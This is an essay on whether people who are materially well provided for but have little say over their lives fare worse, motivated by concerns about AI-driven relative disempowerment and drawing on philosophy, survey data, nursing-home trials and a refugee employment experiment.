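# Material abundance without agency: what the historical record shows about wellbeing

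## What is being asked, and how it could be tested

People live in material abundance without agency when a ruler, an institution or a guardian feeds, houses or enriches them but they have little say in the decisions that shape their lives. Citizens of oil monarchies have lived in some version of this condition, as have residents of company towns and long-stay institutions, adults under legal guardianship, and peoples under colonial administration. Their provision, meaning the goods, money and services they received whether or not they worked or voted, ranged from rations to very high incomes. The question is whether people who have everything they need but decide little are missing anything, and whether the lack shows in how they feel, how long they live or how they rate their lives.

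*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, explains that the question has returned because some forecasters expect AI to make societies so rich that many people need not work, or to take over most economic tasks and leave many people unable to work. One possible result is relative disempowerment, in which people keep or gain wealth in absolute terms but lose influence over the economy and the state.

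### Three kinds of agency

"Having little say" can mean lacking any of at least three things, and people can have plenty of one and almost none of another. Personal choice is control over one's own daily life, such as where to live, what to do, whom to see and how to spend money. A productive role means doing work or holding a position that others need. Collective say is a share in the decisions that bind a whole group, through votes, councils, courts or protest.

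The United Arab Emirates, for example, ranked fourth in the world for freedom to make life choices, according to the local news outlet Sharjah 24 (2026). *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey question behind this ranking asks whether people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. A person can honestly answer yes without ever having had a meaningful vote, and hereditary rulers govern the Emirates. Chan and colleagues note that when Gulf states cut subsidies on necessities after oil prices fell in the 2010s and the public objected, the authorities often responded by restricting civic space. It is harder to judge whether Emiratis have a productive role. The state employed about 90% of the Emirati workforce in 2001, but some of those jobs existed partly to share out oil income, and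 it isn't clear that the work was needed.

Retired people in a democracy have the opposite gap. They can vote and arrange their own days, but they have left their jobs. In large American panel surveys, over 90% of retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. But the 20–30% who feel they were forced out fare worse than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for health and income. This suggests that losing a productive role hurts much more when people have no choice in it.

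A financially dependent spouse who raises children has a productive role, since the family needs the work, and may also have a vote. But she may lack the means to leave. One study in the same review found that financial independence helped women leave unhappy marriages and did not raise divorce among women who were content. So if a dependent spouse is happily married, it may never become apparent that she lacks the means to leave.

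### Power to and power over

Adam Bales, a philosopher who co-wrote the review, gives a more exact account of losing power in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), which separates two notions of power. "Power over" someone is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, above all to build a flourishing life.

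Power over someone need not disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and assigns the positions, but with the team's consent and for the players' good. Bales defines domination as an illegitimate ability to control people, whether or not anyone uses it. Someone always loses under domination, but people can gain "power to" without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients gain capacities too.

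The last two losses in the account are incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Incapacitation is the loss of "power to", meaning that people can no longer get food and shelter, form social ties or make a meaningful life. Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales defines it for humanity as a species, but it also applies fairly naturally to a people inside an empire or a subject inside a state, where it is close to losing collective say.

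People who are well provided for keep much of their "power to", because food, housing and money are a large part of it. The more precise question is therefore whether domination and disenfranchisement still harm them even when they do not lead to incapacitation.

The guardian's motive may matter as well. Bales discusses one view on which power over people is domination unless the holder exercises it for their benefit, and another on which it is not domination if they do in fact benefit. A ruler who pays generous allowances to keep the population quiet dominates them on the first view but not on the second. Bales leans towards calling such cases domination and weighing the harm of it against the benefits.

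### Measuring how a life goes

Most comparisons between countries use life evaluation, a person's own rating of their life as a whole. The polling company Gallup asks people in more than 140 countries to place themselves on an imagined ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Gallup's *World Happiness Report 2026* ranks countries by three-year averages of the answers. The ladder seems to affect those answers. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, gave 1,581 British adults one of five versions of the question and asked them to describe what the top of the scale meant. With the standard wording, 17.3% of their words concerned power or money. Removing the ladder cut that share by more than a third, and removing "top" and "bottom" as well cut it by more than half. The sample was only British, and most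 of the words were about other things even with the standard wording, but the ladder may still inflate the scores of populations that know they are rich.

Surveys of daily mood ask whether people felt enjoyment, worry, sadness or anger during much of the previous day. The answers depend heavily on how people spend their time. Some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day as people with jobs, because leisure replaces work they did not enjoy, even though their satisfaction with life falls sharply. A researcher who had only the mood data would conclude that losing a job does little harm, and could easily make the same mistake about any population with money and free time. Mood and life evaluation also have partly different predictors across countries. In the models of Helliwell and colleagues, national income predicts life evaluation but not positive emotion,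 while satisfaction with one's freedom predicts both.

A sense of purpose is distinct from life evaluation and mood. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) recommends recording it alongside them under the heading of eudaimonia, the feeling that one is living well and doing worthwhile things. People with a stronger sense of purpose tend to be more satisfied with their lives, but the pattern can reverse when countries are compared. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a research synthesis from 2023, reports a correlation of −0.33 between a country's average sense of meaning and its average life satisfaction. The suggested explanation is that religion is stronger in poor countries and gives meaning to hard lives. The figure comes from a single study, and according to *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, no other known study compares meaning across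 so many countries. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* shows a milder divergence, with Denmark and Finland at the top on the ladder but 13th and 22nd on a broader score that includes purpose.

A further problem with purpose scales is that many count feeling autonomous as part of eudaimonia, so people with little control over their lives will score lower partly by definition. Their low scores are therefore not independent evidence that the lack of control harmed them.

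Physical health can be measured without relying on what people tell an interviewer. In a Danish study of plant closures that Chan and colleagues cite, mortality among workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher in the year of the loss and still 11% higher twenty years later. Denmark has a strong welfare state, so losing work can do bodily harm that a safety net fails to prevent. Good health is harder to interpret, because long lives among well-provided people may reflect only good medical care.

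Suicide rates match the other measures of wellbeing poorly. Case and Deaton (2017), in *Suicide, Age, and Well-Being*, found that American men were almost four times as likely as women to kill themselves, though they rated their lives only slightly lower. Earlier work they discuss found that suicide was more common in the American states where people were more satisfied. Physical pain predicted suicide much better, and Case and Deaton left it unresolved whether either suicide or life evaluation is a useful overall measure of a population's wellbeing. The records are also uneven, since only 86 of the 183 member states for which the WHO estimated suicide rates in 2021 had good-quality death registration. At the American rate in Case and Deaton's chapter, 12.6 per 100,000 people a year, an island of 10,000 would expect little more than one suicide a year, so two or three deaths could greatly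 change how well its people appear to be doing.

### Adaptive preferences

A deeper problem with self-reports is that people who cannot have something may stop wanting it and then report that they are satisfied. An adaptive preference is a want or a satisfaction that has adjusted in this way to what a person is allowed to have. The classic statement is the social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, which discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If only satisfied wants count, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm. But his indifference can hardly justify the exclusion, because he thinks the grapes are sour as a result of expecting to go without them.

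The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue against happiness as a measure of wellbeing: a hungry and homeless person may score well after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". Sen had deprivation in mind, and his argument is harder to apply to people who are well fed. The philosopher Serene Khader, whose account Robeyns summarises in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if it arose in conditions bad for flourishing, and if the person would not have formed it in better ones. A prosperous person's indifference to voting meets the first condition only if having a say is part of basic flourishing, which is the point in dispute. Elster's version avoids this circularity because it concerns only how the preference arose. It also suggests a test, which is to see whether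 people start to want a say once they can realistically get one.

There is some evidence that adaptation happens. Tania Burchardt, using a study of British people born in 1970, found that past disadvantage strongly influenced which sixteen-year-olds chose to stay in education when all of them could. But Robeyns also reports David Clark's conclusion that the evidence from development studies gives the idea only limited support. Khader warns outsiders against mistaking a practical constraint for a state of mind, a sensible trade-off for resignation, or an unfamiliar way of flourishing for a lack of it. It seems reasonable to give somewhat less weight, but still some, to contentment among people who never had an alternative.

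### The comparison that history rarely supplies

The ideal test has two dimensions, provision and collective say, each high or low. The table gives one present-day country for each combination, with its average life evaluation for 2023–2025 from Helliwell and colleagues.

| | High say | Low say |
|---|---|---|
| **High provision** | Norway (7.2) | United Arab Emirates (6.8) |
| **Low provision** | India (4.5) | Afghanistan (1.4) |

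The top row is the relevant one here, and it shows that comparing a single pair of countries can settle little. Norway scores 0.4 points higher than the Emirates, but the United States scores the same as the Emirates (6.8). The scores also cover all residents, including foreigners, not only the citizens who receive generous state benefits.

A proper experiment would give many similar communities the same ample provision and randomly choose which ones governed themselves. It would have to run for decades, because self-government may matter most when the provider's money or goodwill runs out. It would also have to vary personal choice and productive role separately, which would increase the number of cells from four to sixteen. Nobody has run such an experiment on whole societies, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so ethically.

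There are few clear historical cases of people who were well provided for but had little say over their lives. Guardians often provided badly, leaving the people nominally in their care poor, and many took control by force. UN News reported in *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) that conflict, violence, abuse, loss and isolation are strongly linked to suicidal behaviour, and that suicide rates are high among Indigenous peoples and prisoners. Both groups are especially relevant here, but their suicide rates alone cannot separate the effect of having no say from the effect of violence. A people that moves from subsistence to a cash economy within a generation may also suffer from the speed of the change, whoever is in charge.

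Cultural destruction, such as the suppression of a language or the removal of children from their families, is the most difficult case. It is harmful in itself, which is a reason to adjust for it. But a people with a real say would probably have refused it. To that extent, it is one of the ways powerlessness causes harm, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect under study.

Most of these complications make a lack of say look worse than it may be. In rich autocracies, the bias can make it look better. People who remember poverty may judge their lives by that standard, and some may be careful about what they tell a stranger. The OECD advises interviewers to give respondents privacy, and notes that people give higher ratings by telephone than face to face. Closed institutions present a different problem, because residents tend to lose personal choice, a productive role and collective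 say at once, and many were ill or poor before they arrived.

The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where one thing changed and the rest stayed roughly the same. A German study in the review by Chan and colleagues describes such a case, though it concerns social standing rather than political say. It followed unemployed people who reached pension age and became "retired". Their income and daily routine hardly changed, yet their satisfaction with life rose significantly.

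## Why having a say might matter to people who lack nothing

Even if a ruler already meets people's needs, having a say in politics might give them the same kind of social standing that the German retirees gained. It might also keep the ruler providing for them, meet a psychological need, show them respect, or be worth having whether or not it improves anyone's life. These theories lead to different expectations about a prosperous population without a say, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

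### Protection against a neglectful guardian

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people's interests are safe only when they can stand up for those interests themselves, even if their rulers mean well. He thought the Parliament of his day sincerely wanted to help the working classes, who had almost no part in choosing it, and was if anything too lavish with them. Yet its members hardly ever looked at a question as a working man would. For example, nearly all the leading members assumed that employers were right about strikes, and Mill thought that anyone who had studied the matter knew better. So a ruler can provide generously and still misjudge what people need.

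The best-known modern evidence comes from famines. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, observes that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Nearly 30 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1958–61 while the government left its failed policies in place for three years, with no opposition party or free newspaper to challenge them. India's last famine was in 1943, four years before independence, although the country later had severe droughts. Famines are fairly easy to prevent, for instance by creating paid work so the poorest can buy food, and a government that faces elections has a strong reason to do so.

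Sen calls famine the easiest case, and rich autocracies avoid it too. His discussion of Indonesia is more relevant to those countries. Indonesians may not have missed democracy much during decades of growth, but in the financial crisis of the late 1990s, the people who lost their livelihoods could not make themselves heard. If having a say protects people in this way, a well-supplied population without one should look fine until the money runs short or the ruler loses interest, so surveys from good years can measure very little of that protection.

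Present comfort is weak evidence of security. Suppose a guardian, meaning someone entitled to decide for others in their interest, has a 1% chance each year of turning neglectful. The chance that this happens at some point in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For a guardian with a 0.1% annual risk, it is only about 10%. But people would struggle to tell the two apart from experience, because the riskier guardian would still have a 74% chance of getting through the first thirty years without a lapse, compared with 97% for the safer one.

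The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, but it may fall as institutions settle or rise as power corrupts. Having a say could be very valuable even if it didn't lower the 1% risk. If nobody can remove a neglectful guardian, people should expect to spend about 37 of the hundred years under neglect. If they can replace the guardian after four years of neglect with another who carries the same risk, they should expect about four.

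In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) accepts that having a vote does not guarantee that a government will look after you, but he thinks people without one can be "pretty sure" of serious harm through neglect or outright damage. The United Arab Emirates is evidence against this, because its citizens have received generous state support for decades without a meaningful vote. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that their position is less secure than it looks.

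### Autonomy and competence as psychological needs

Mill also thought that a despot who saw everything and always governed well would still harm his subjects. He expected them to grow passive, because few people think hard about questions they have no chance of affecting. He also expected their sympathies to shrink, because people who do nothing for their country stop caring about it.

Psychologists have developed a more testable version of this idea. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) set out self-determination theory, which holds that people have three innate psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling effective at what they do) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). They compare these to a plant's need for water, which one can discover by seeing what happens to the plant without it. They argue that people need all three to be psychologically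 healthy, whether or not they consciously value them.

Ryan and Deci (2022) describe autonomy as acting with a full sense of volition, endorsement and choice. Its opposite is feeling pressured, for example by fear of punishment or by a reward that depends on good behaviour. People can therefore follow a rule autonomously if they agree with it, and the theory does not single out having a say in collective decisions as especially important. A woman who supports her country's monarchy, runs her own household and does skilled work could meet all three needs without ever voting.

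The theory does predict harm when a guardian takes over daily decisions or leaves people with nothing challenging to do. It is mainly about personal choice and a productive role. It also suggests that an unconditional allowance need not reduce anyone's autonomy, but that an allowance the ruler withdraws from critics puts pressure on everyone who receives it.

Deci and Ryan also argue that while hungry people usually look harder for food, people whose psychological needs go unmet often stop trying to meet them. They may become compliant or helpless, or settle for a substitute. Deci and Ryan call these responses defensive adaptations and hold that such adaptations damage vitality and health even in people who say they value them.

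The claim is testable, which is a point in its favour. It would count against the claim if a population had little control over daily life for a long time and still showed normal energy, mental health and physical health. Ryan and Deci cite hundreds of studies in which people with autonomous motives show more vitality, persistence and wellbeing, but these findings concern people's reasons for doing particular things, and applying them to systems of government requires a large inference. Trials that gave nursing home residents more choice are more directly relevant.

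### Caring how decisions are made

University staff are often unhappy about a decision when nobody consulted them, even if they fully agree with it. The economists Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) use this example in *Introducing Procedural Utility* to introduce the wellbeing that people get from how decisions are made, apart from their outcomes. They trace it to the three needs that Deci and Ryan describe, but they give political institutions a more direct role. They expect democracy to raise wellbeing and hierarchy to lower it.

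One study followed people and companies through court-ordered arbitration in the United States, in disputes worth up to $800,000. Whether the parties accepted the result depended much more on whether they thought the process was fair than on how much money they got. Another study found that offering villagers money to accept an unwanted facility nearby reduced their support for it, apparently because they saw the offer as a bribe. This suggests that generous provision may not make up for having no say.

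Wanting a say does not necessarily mean wanting to vote on everything. In a survey of 900 people about how to choose the site for such a facility, 79% found negotiation acceptable, but only 39% found a referendum acceptable. Only 20% approved of paying people to accept the site, fewer than approved of drawing lots.

The evidence is mixed on how much procedures matter to people who are already doing well. Frey and colleagues report that people in lawsuits care less about the process when they win, which suggests that people who lack nothing would not much mind having no say. However, British workers who were involved in decisions about pay were more satisfied with their pay, and the gain was as large for the well paid as for the badly paid.

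Frey and colleagues also expect procedures to matter more when leaving is hard. For example, 82% of people in one survey thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, but only 63% objected to a similar increase when buyers had more alternatives. Leaving a country is much harder than changing shops, especially if emigrants lose their benefits. So prosperous people without a say might lose a modest amount of wellbeing, and more after decisions that go against them.

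Some of this loss may be avoidable without democracy. The parties in the arbitration study did not decide their own cases, but they seem to have valued a hearing and respectful treatment. A ruler who answers petitions and explains decisions might provide much the same. Swiss cantons differ in the rights they give citizens to vote on laws, so studies of them better test whether the vote itself adds anything.

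### A say as valuable in itself

Sen values political participation for its own sake as well as for its usefulness in preventing disasters. He regards exclusion from the political life of one's community as a major deprivation. Elsewhere he distinguishes a person's wellbeing from their agency, by which he means their pursuit of whatever goals they have reason to value. A person can have one without the other because many goals have little to do with one's own welfare. Someone who wants to end cruelty to animals, for example, may be comfortable and healthy under a ruler who forbids campaigning, but she cannot do what matters most to her.

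The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument that a good life involves more than good experiences. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank, and asked whether they should plug in for life. He thought they should not, because people want to actually do things and to be a certain kind of person. The argument may show that something besides experience matters, but it does not show that having a political say matters. A person could refuse the machine because she wants real friends and still have no interest in voting.

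Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, argues that a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still unfree. For Pettit, freedom requires non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will. Mill had made a similar point about a despot who allows free newspapers and elected councils. The despot's subjects might enjoy a good deal of liberty, but they would know that he could take it back, and would remain "legally slaves" of an indulgent master.

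The case of the kindly master shows how this theory differs from the protection theory. If the guardian in the earlier calculation had no chance of turning neglectful, there would be nothing left to protect people from. Pettit would still object, because they would depend on the guardian's will for everything they had. A slave with a kindly master may also learn to flatter him and watch his moods, which could well show up in surveys, but Pettit's objection doesn't depend on it.

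No data on wellbeing can refute this fourth theory, which holds that domination is wrong in itself. If a perfect study found that people without a say were just as happy, healthy and purposeful as everyone else, the finding would seriously weaken the psychological and procedural theories but not this one. Finding that such people were miserable would not support it either. The theory has to be judged on the arguments, and these leave open how much a say is worth. Someone could value having a say for its own sake and still give it up for ten more years of healthy life.

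### The case for guardians

Plato's *Republic* contains the classic argument for handing government to the people who are best at it. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, finds versions of the same idea in Confucius and in Lenin's theory of the vanguard party. These rulers, or guardians, need to know what is good for people, know how to bring it about, and have the virtue to pursue it. Dahl warns against rejecting the idea just because corrupt regimes have used it as an excuse, since they have used democratic ideas that way too.

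In *On Democracy*, Dahl imagines guardians who give everyone's interests equal weight and claim only to know better how to serve them. They could argue that people already trust doctors and pilots with their lives, that parents decide for their children, and that most adults regret some of their own choices. Guardians who have kept a population prosperous for decades can also point to their record, while voters choosing an untested party usually have no such record to point to.

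Dahl replies that a patient can take a doctor's advice and still decide whether to have the treatment, whereas a government can enforce its decisions with prison. He adds that governing involves ethical trade-offs that no science can settle, such as whether to preserve a wilderness if miners would lose their jobs. In his lecture, he applies this to nuclear weapons, where the case for expert rule looks particularly strong. Whether to retaliate after an enemy has destroyed your cities is largely a moral question, and Dahl sees no reason to think that nuclear strategists are better than other people at answering it.

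He also expects even wise guardians to abuse their power within a few years or a few generations. It is unclear who would choose the first guardians or dismiss bad ones. If guardians chose their own successors, power could easily pass from the talented to a few families.

The arguments about corruption and succession seem the strongest, but they are forms of the protection theory, so their strength depends on how often guardians become bad rulers. The argument about trade-offs is weaker than it first appears. It shows that experts have no special authority on moral questions, but not that majorities do. Guardians could also ask people what they value and then work out how to achieve it.

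Sen offers a partial answer to this last suggestion. He argues that people come to understand their needs partly by discussing them in public, so a guardian who suppresses debate has no settled list of needs to consult. His example is the Indian state of Kerala, where, after wide public discussion of family size, the fertility rate fell without coercion to 1.7 children per woman, below China's 1.9. But Kerala also had very high female literacy, so it is hard to know how much the discussion contributed.

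The philosopher David Estlund raises a difficulty for people who think that being ruled by others is wrong in itself. Most people believe that adults have a right against paternalism, so others should not override or bypass their choices for their own good. But people usually think this right weakens when someone lacks the relevant competence. If a right not to be ruled works the same way, its defenders cannot ignore rulers' claims to know better.

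Tests of competence are suspect because the rulers usually set them. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, accepted despotism over peoples he considered not advanced enough for representative government.

### Hedonism and adaptation

Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. They can accept that having a say protects people, meets a psychological need or makes them feel respected, since all of these affect experience, but they must deny that it is good for people in itself. On this view, people who feel just as good over their whole lives without a say are missing nothing. Hedonists can also attribute the reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine to attachment to a familiar life, since someone who learned that she had been in the machine all along might not want to leave.

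This position is stronger because people get used to many changes in their circumstances, and may get used to having no say. The loss would then hurt most soon after a ruler took power and less over time, and people born under the ruler might never feel it. But people can get used to abundance too, so generous provision may not keep them happy. Deci and Ryan would expect lasting damage to vitality and health where people lose control of their daily lives, so following the same people for many years could help settle the disagreement.

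We can also look at what people choose when they get the chance. India's government suspended many civil and political rights in 1975, and voters removed it in 1977. Sen takes this as evidence that even very poor people care about basic liberties. But the government had also carried out a mass sterilisation campaign, often by force, and some voters were presumably punishing it for that. The evidence also comes from people who had already been voting for decades.

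People who have never had a vote are harder to study. According to an article in openDemocracy, Sen pointed out that one would need evidence from many countries to show that poor people are indifferent to political rights, and that many of the relevant governments do not allow the freedoms needed to collect it. Mill was confident that any education worth the name, even one provided by a despot, eventually leads people to demand control over their own actions. The oil monarchies have spent heavily on schools and universities, so if he was right, their citizens should increasingly want a say.

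## Experiments that gave choice or work to people already provided for

People in nursing homes and refugee camps receive food and shelter whatever they do, but others make most of their decisions. Researchers can therefore keep this support the same, give some people a little choice or a job, and see whether they do better than a comparison group. The trials so far are short and most are small, and the best-known one provides much weaker evidence than its reputation suggests.

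### Two floors of a nursing home

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many old people in institutions were frail partly because they had almost nothing to decide. If so, some of the frailty should be reversible. They tested the idea on 91 residents of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, and published the results in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976).

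The home's administrator held a meeting on each of two floors. She told the 47 residents in the trial on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could decide how to arrange their rooms and which night to see a film, and they should speak up if they wanted something changed. Each could also choose a plant to look after. She told the 44 on the second floor that the staff were responsible for their care. They also got a plant and a film, but nurses watered the plants and the staff chose the night. Both groups therefore received much the same goods, but only the fourth-floor residents were put in charge of them.

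Over the next three weeks, the fourth-floor residents became more alert and active than those on the second floor, and their general sense of wellbeing improved. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* records that average happiness, as rated by staff, rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. These ratings cover only 45 of the 91 residents. The second floor's decline accounts for almost a third of the widening of the gap between the floors, so the talk about staff responsibility may itself have done some harm. The trial did not include a third floor that heard no talk, so it is impossible to tell how much the extra choice helped.

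The more serious flaw is that everyone on a floor got the same treatment. Langer and Rodin picked two floors with similar residents and chose at random which floor would hear which talk. However many people live on each floor, the trial compares only two floors, and any other difference between them could be mistaken for an effect of choice. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, a critical article for The Skeptic, suggests that one floor might have had fitter residents, more sunshine or kinder staff.

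Measuring happiness before and after the talks helps account for lasting differences between the floors, such as how much sun they get. It doesn't account for anything that changed on one floor during the three weeks, such as a new nurse or a bout of flu. Giving everyone on a floor the same talk was meant to stop residents from comparing notes with neighbours who had heard something different. But a sound trial would have needed many floors, preferably in many homes.

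### The death rates and the erratum

When Rodin and Langer followed up eighteen months later, nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more favourably. Seven of the 47 residents on that floor (15%) had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30%).

The original calculation gave a z-score of 3.14 for the difference in deaths. If choice had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 600 trials. A short correction the following year changed the score to 1.73, which would arise by chance about once in 12 trials. The correction called the result "only marginally significant" and advised more caution. Few people seem to have noticed it, since Hall counts more than 900 citations of the original paper and perhaps as few as three of the correction. A recent article on ageing, *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, still credits Langer and Rodin with demonstrating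 health benefits.

The trial can't establish whether having more choice keeps old people alive, so Hall goes too far in concluding that the treatment had no true effect on mortality. On the corrected figures, the data are compatible with anything from a slightly higher death rate on the fourth floor to one about 32 percentage points lower. The real uncertainty is greater, because this range assumes that Langer and Rodin assigned residents individually, which they did not. There were only 20 deaths in all, and moving three from one floor to the other would have left ten on each.

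If the effect was real, it may not have come from choice. According to the trade publication McKnight's, James Coyne, a clinical psychologist and one of the study's harshest critics, thinks changes in everyday health behaviour could explain why residents do better with plants or pets. Someone who gets up to water a plant, for example, moves more. That would be a good reason to hand out plants, but it would be little evidence about whether people need to run their own lives.

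### Visits that residents could control or predict

Richard Schulz (1976) avoided the problem with floors by randomly assigning 40 residents of a retirement home individually to four groups. Students visited three of the groups over about two months. The first group decided when the visitor came and how long the visit lasted. The second had no control but knew in advance when to expect the visitor. The third got visits without warning, and the fourth got none.

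Residents who controlled the visits ended up healthier and more active than those who got surprise visits or no visits, but residents who could only predict the visits did about as well. This suggests that a reliable guardian could provide much of the benefit without letting residents decide anything. With about ten people in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for control.

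Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) checked on the residents two to three and a half years after the visits had stopped. Those who had been able to control or predict their visits had declined sharply, while the other two groups had stayed fairly stable. Loneliness alone does not easily explain this, since the residents who got surprise visits had lost their visitors too.

The contrast with Connecticut may arise because Langer and Rodin's residents came to see themselves as capable people, a belief that could outlast the study, whereas the residents who could summon a student lost that power when the student left. If so, giving people control and then withdrawing it may be worse than never giving it, which would matter for any population whose freedoms depend on a ruler's goodwill. But the evidence is thin. It comes from perhaps twenty elderly people, some of whom would have declined anyway.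 The residents who could predict their visits but not control them also declined, so both groups may have suffered from losing something they had come to rely on.

### Later research in care homes

Later trials have done little to settle the matter. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes a similar experiment with only 14 residents in each group. *An intervention targeting fundamental values among caregivers at residential facilities* (Roos, Silén and colleagues, 2016) reports a much better designed trial, which randomly assigned care units across 12 Swedish facilities. But the intervention was aimed at the caregivers' values, so the trial is only an indirect test of giving residents more choice.

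The fullest review is *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* (2023), by Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, including Richard Ryan, who helped to devise self-determination theory. The team searched for studies from any year that measured both autonomy and wellbeing among aged care residents, and found only two randomised trials, which were too different to combine. Interventions built around autonomy reduced residents' anxiety in one trial and increased their physical activity in the other.

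The rest of the evidence is correlational. Across 18 studies, residents who experienced more autonomy also had higher wellbeing. The correlation was 0.33, which is fairly large for psychology but means the two measures share only about 11% of their variation. Healthier residents can do more for themselves and probably also feel better, so some of the link would exist even if autonomy had no effect. The measures also overlap, because several of the studies counted enjoyment of activities or closeness to other people as part of autonomy, and these are themselves close to wellbeing. When researchers asked more narrowly whether residents felt heard and respected, the correlation was 0.26.

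Feeling controlled had a weaker link with wellbeing (−0.16). It was associated with worse psychological wellbeing (−0.28) but not with physical wellbeing (0.02), which doesn't fit Deci and Ryan's expectation that thwarted needs damage health as well as mood. The link was stronger in samples with more men and close to zero in all-female samples. These figures come from only eight studies, so the difference between men and women may not replicate.

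*Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents*, a review of 41 studies, reports that residents want to decide when to get up, what to wear and who shares their room, and that some also want a say in bigger decisions. But some of the residents quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues were glad to stop cooking, and one said of managing alone, "I didn't want to". They minded much more about rules that ignored what they could still do, such as a six o'clock bedtime.

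### Paid work in a refugee camp

The strongest trial in this area, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a job benefits people beyond the money it brings in. The researchers recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, most of whom had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. The refugees received rations but could not legally take formal jobs, and military checkpoints made it risky to look for informal work outside the camps. At the start, 78% of participants screened positive for depression.

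The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps, with five participants in each, to one of three groups for eight weeks. Like Langer and Rodin, they gave everyone in the same place the same treatment, but they had 149 places instead of two, so differences between places should largely cancel out. The control group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a short survey. The cash group received 450 taka (about $5.30) a week for the same survey, enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume. The work group earned 450 taka a week on average by working about three days a week.

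The job was to walk around the block four times a day and record on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told the workers that the information would be useful to aid organisations in planning their services. At least 98% of the workers completed their sheets in every week of the trial.

The table shows how much better the work and cash groups did than the control group. The overall index combines the study's seven psychosocial measures. The figures for the separate measures are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread.

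| | Paid work | Same cash without work |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Overall index, men | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Overall index, women | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Relief from depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Sense of control over life | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Cash had too small an effect on the overall index to distinguish from zero, while work had a clear effect nearly four times as large. Workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, where a wish to please the interviewer is less likely to raise scores. The fall in depression was larger than the 0.15 standard deviations that another study found for a year of weekly counselling in the same camps. It was still modest in absolute terms. A gain of 0.24 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 59th percentile, and roughly three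 quarters of the workers still screened positive for depression at the end.

Life satisfaction was the exception. It rose almost as much with cash as with work, and the difference could easily be chance. If the researchers had measured only life satisfaction, they would have had little reason to think a job was better than an allowance. The pattern is the reverse among unemployed people in rich countries, whose life satisfaction suffers more than their mood.

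At the end of the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers a surprise extra week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. The share willing to work for nothing was 66% according to the paper's abstract and nearer 70% according to the main text. More than half of all the workers chose the unpaid job over a brief survey that paid 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had in savings. Nearly everyone who signed up for the extra week did the work.

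Some workers may have hoped the job would lead to another one. The researchers told them it would not, and found that giving workers a certificate had no effect on wellbeing. Six weeks later, the workers were no more likely than the cash group to have found a job or to expect one. These results make the hope of future work a less likely explanation, but don't rule it out.

It is less clear why the work helped. A calendar of working days made no difference, which counts somewhat against the idea that people mainly needed structure, and workers did not become much more sociable. The best clue is that workers felt more valuable to their families than the cash group did. Wellbeing also dropped by about 0.1 standard deviations for each extra day since a person had last worked, so doing the work seems to have mattered, not only having a job.

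Men gained a good deal from work and almost nothing from cash, while women gained something from both. Men given cash tended to rate their value to their families slightly lower than the control group did. An earlier version of the paper by Hussam and colleagues, from 2021, described the benefits of work as concentrated among men. But the trial included only 223 women at the end, compared with 503 men, and a direct test did not show that work affected the two groups differently. The women were also a select group, because they could take part only if their husbands agreed.

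The cash itself may have given women some personal choice. Women who received it, with or without a job, became more likely to think that women should make household decisions and less tolerant of violence by a partner. An allowance paid directly to a dependent person can therefore change who makes decisions at home, even if nothing changes outside it.

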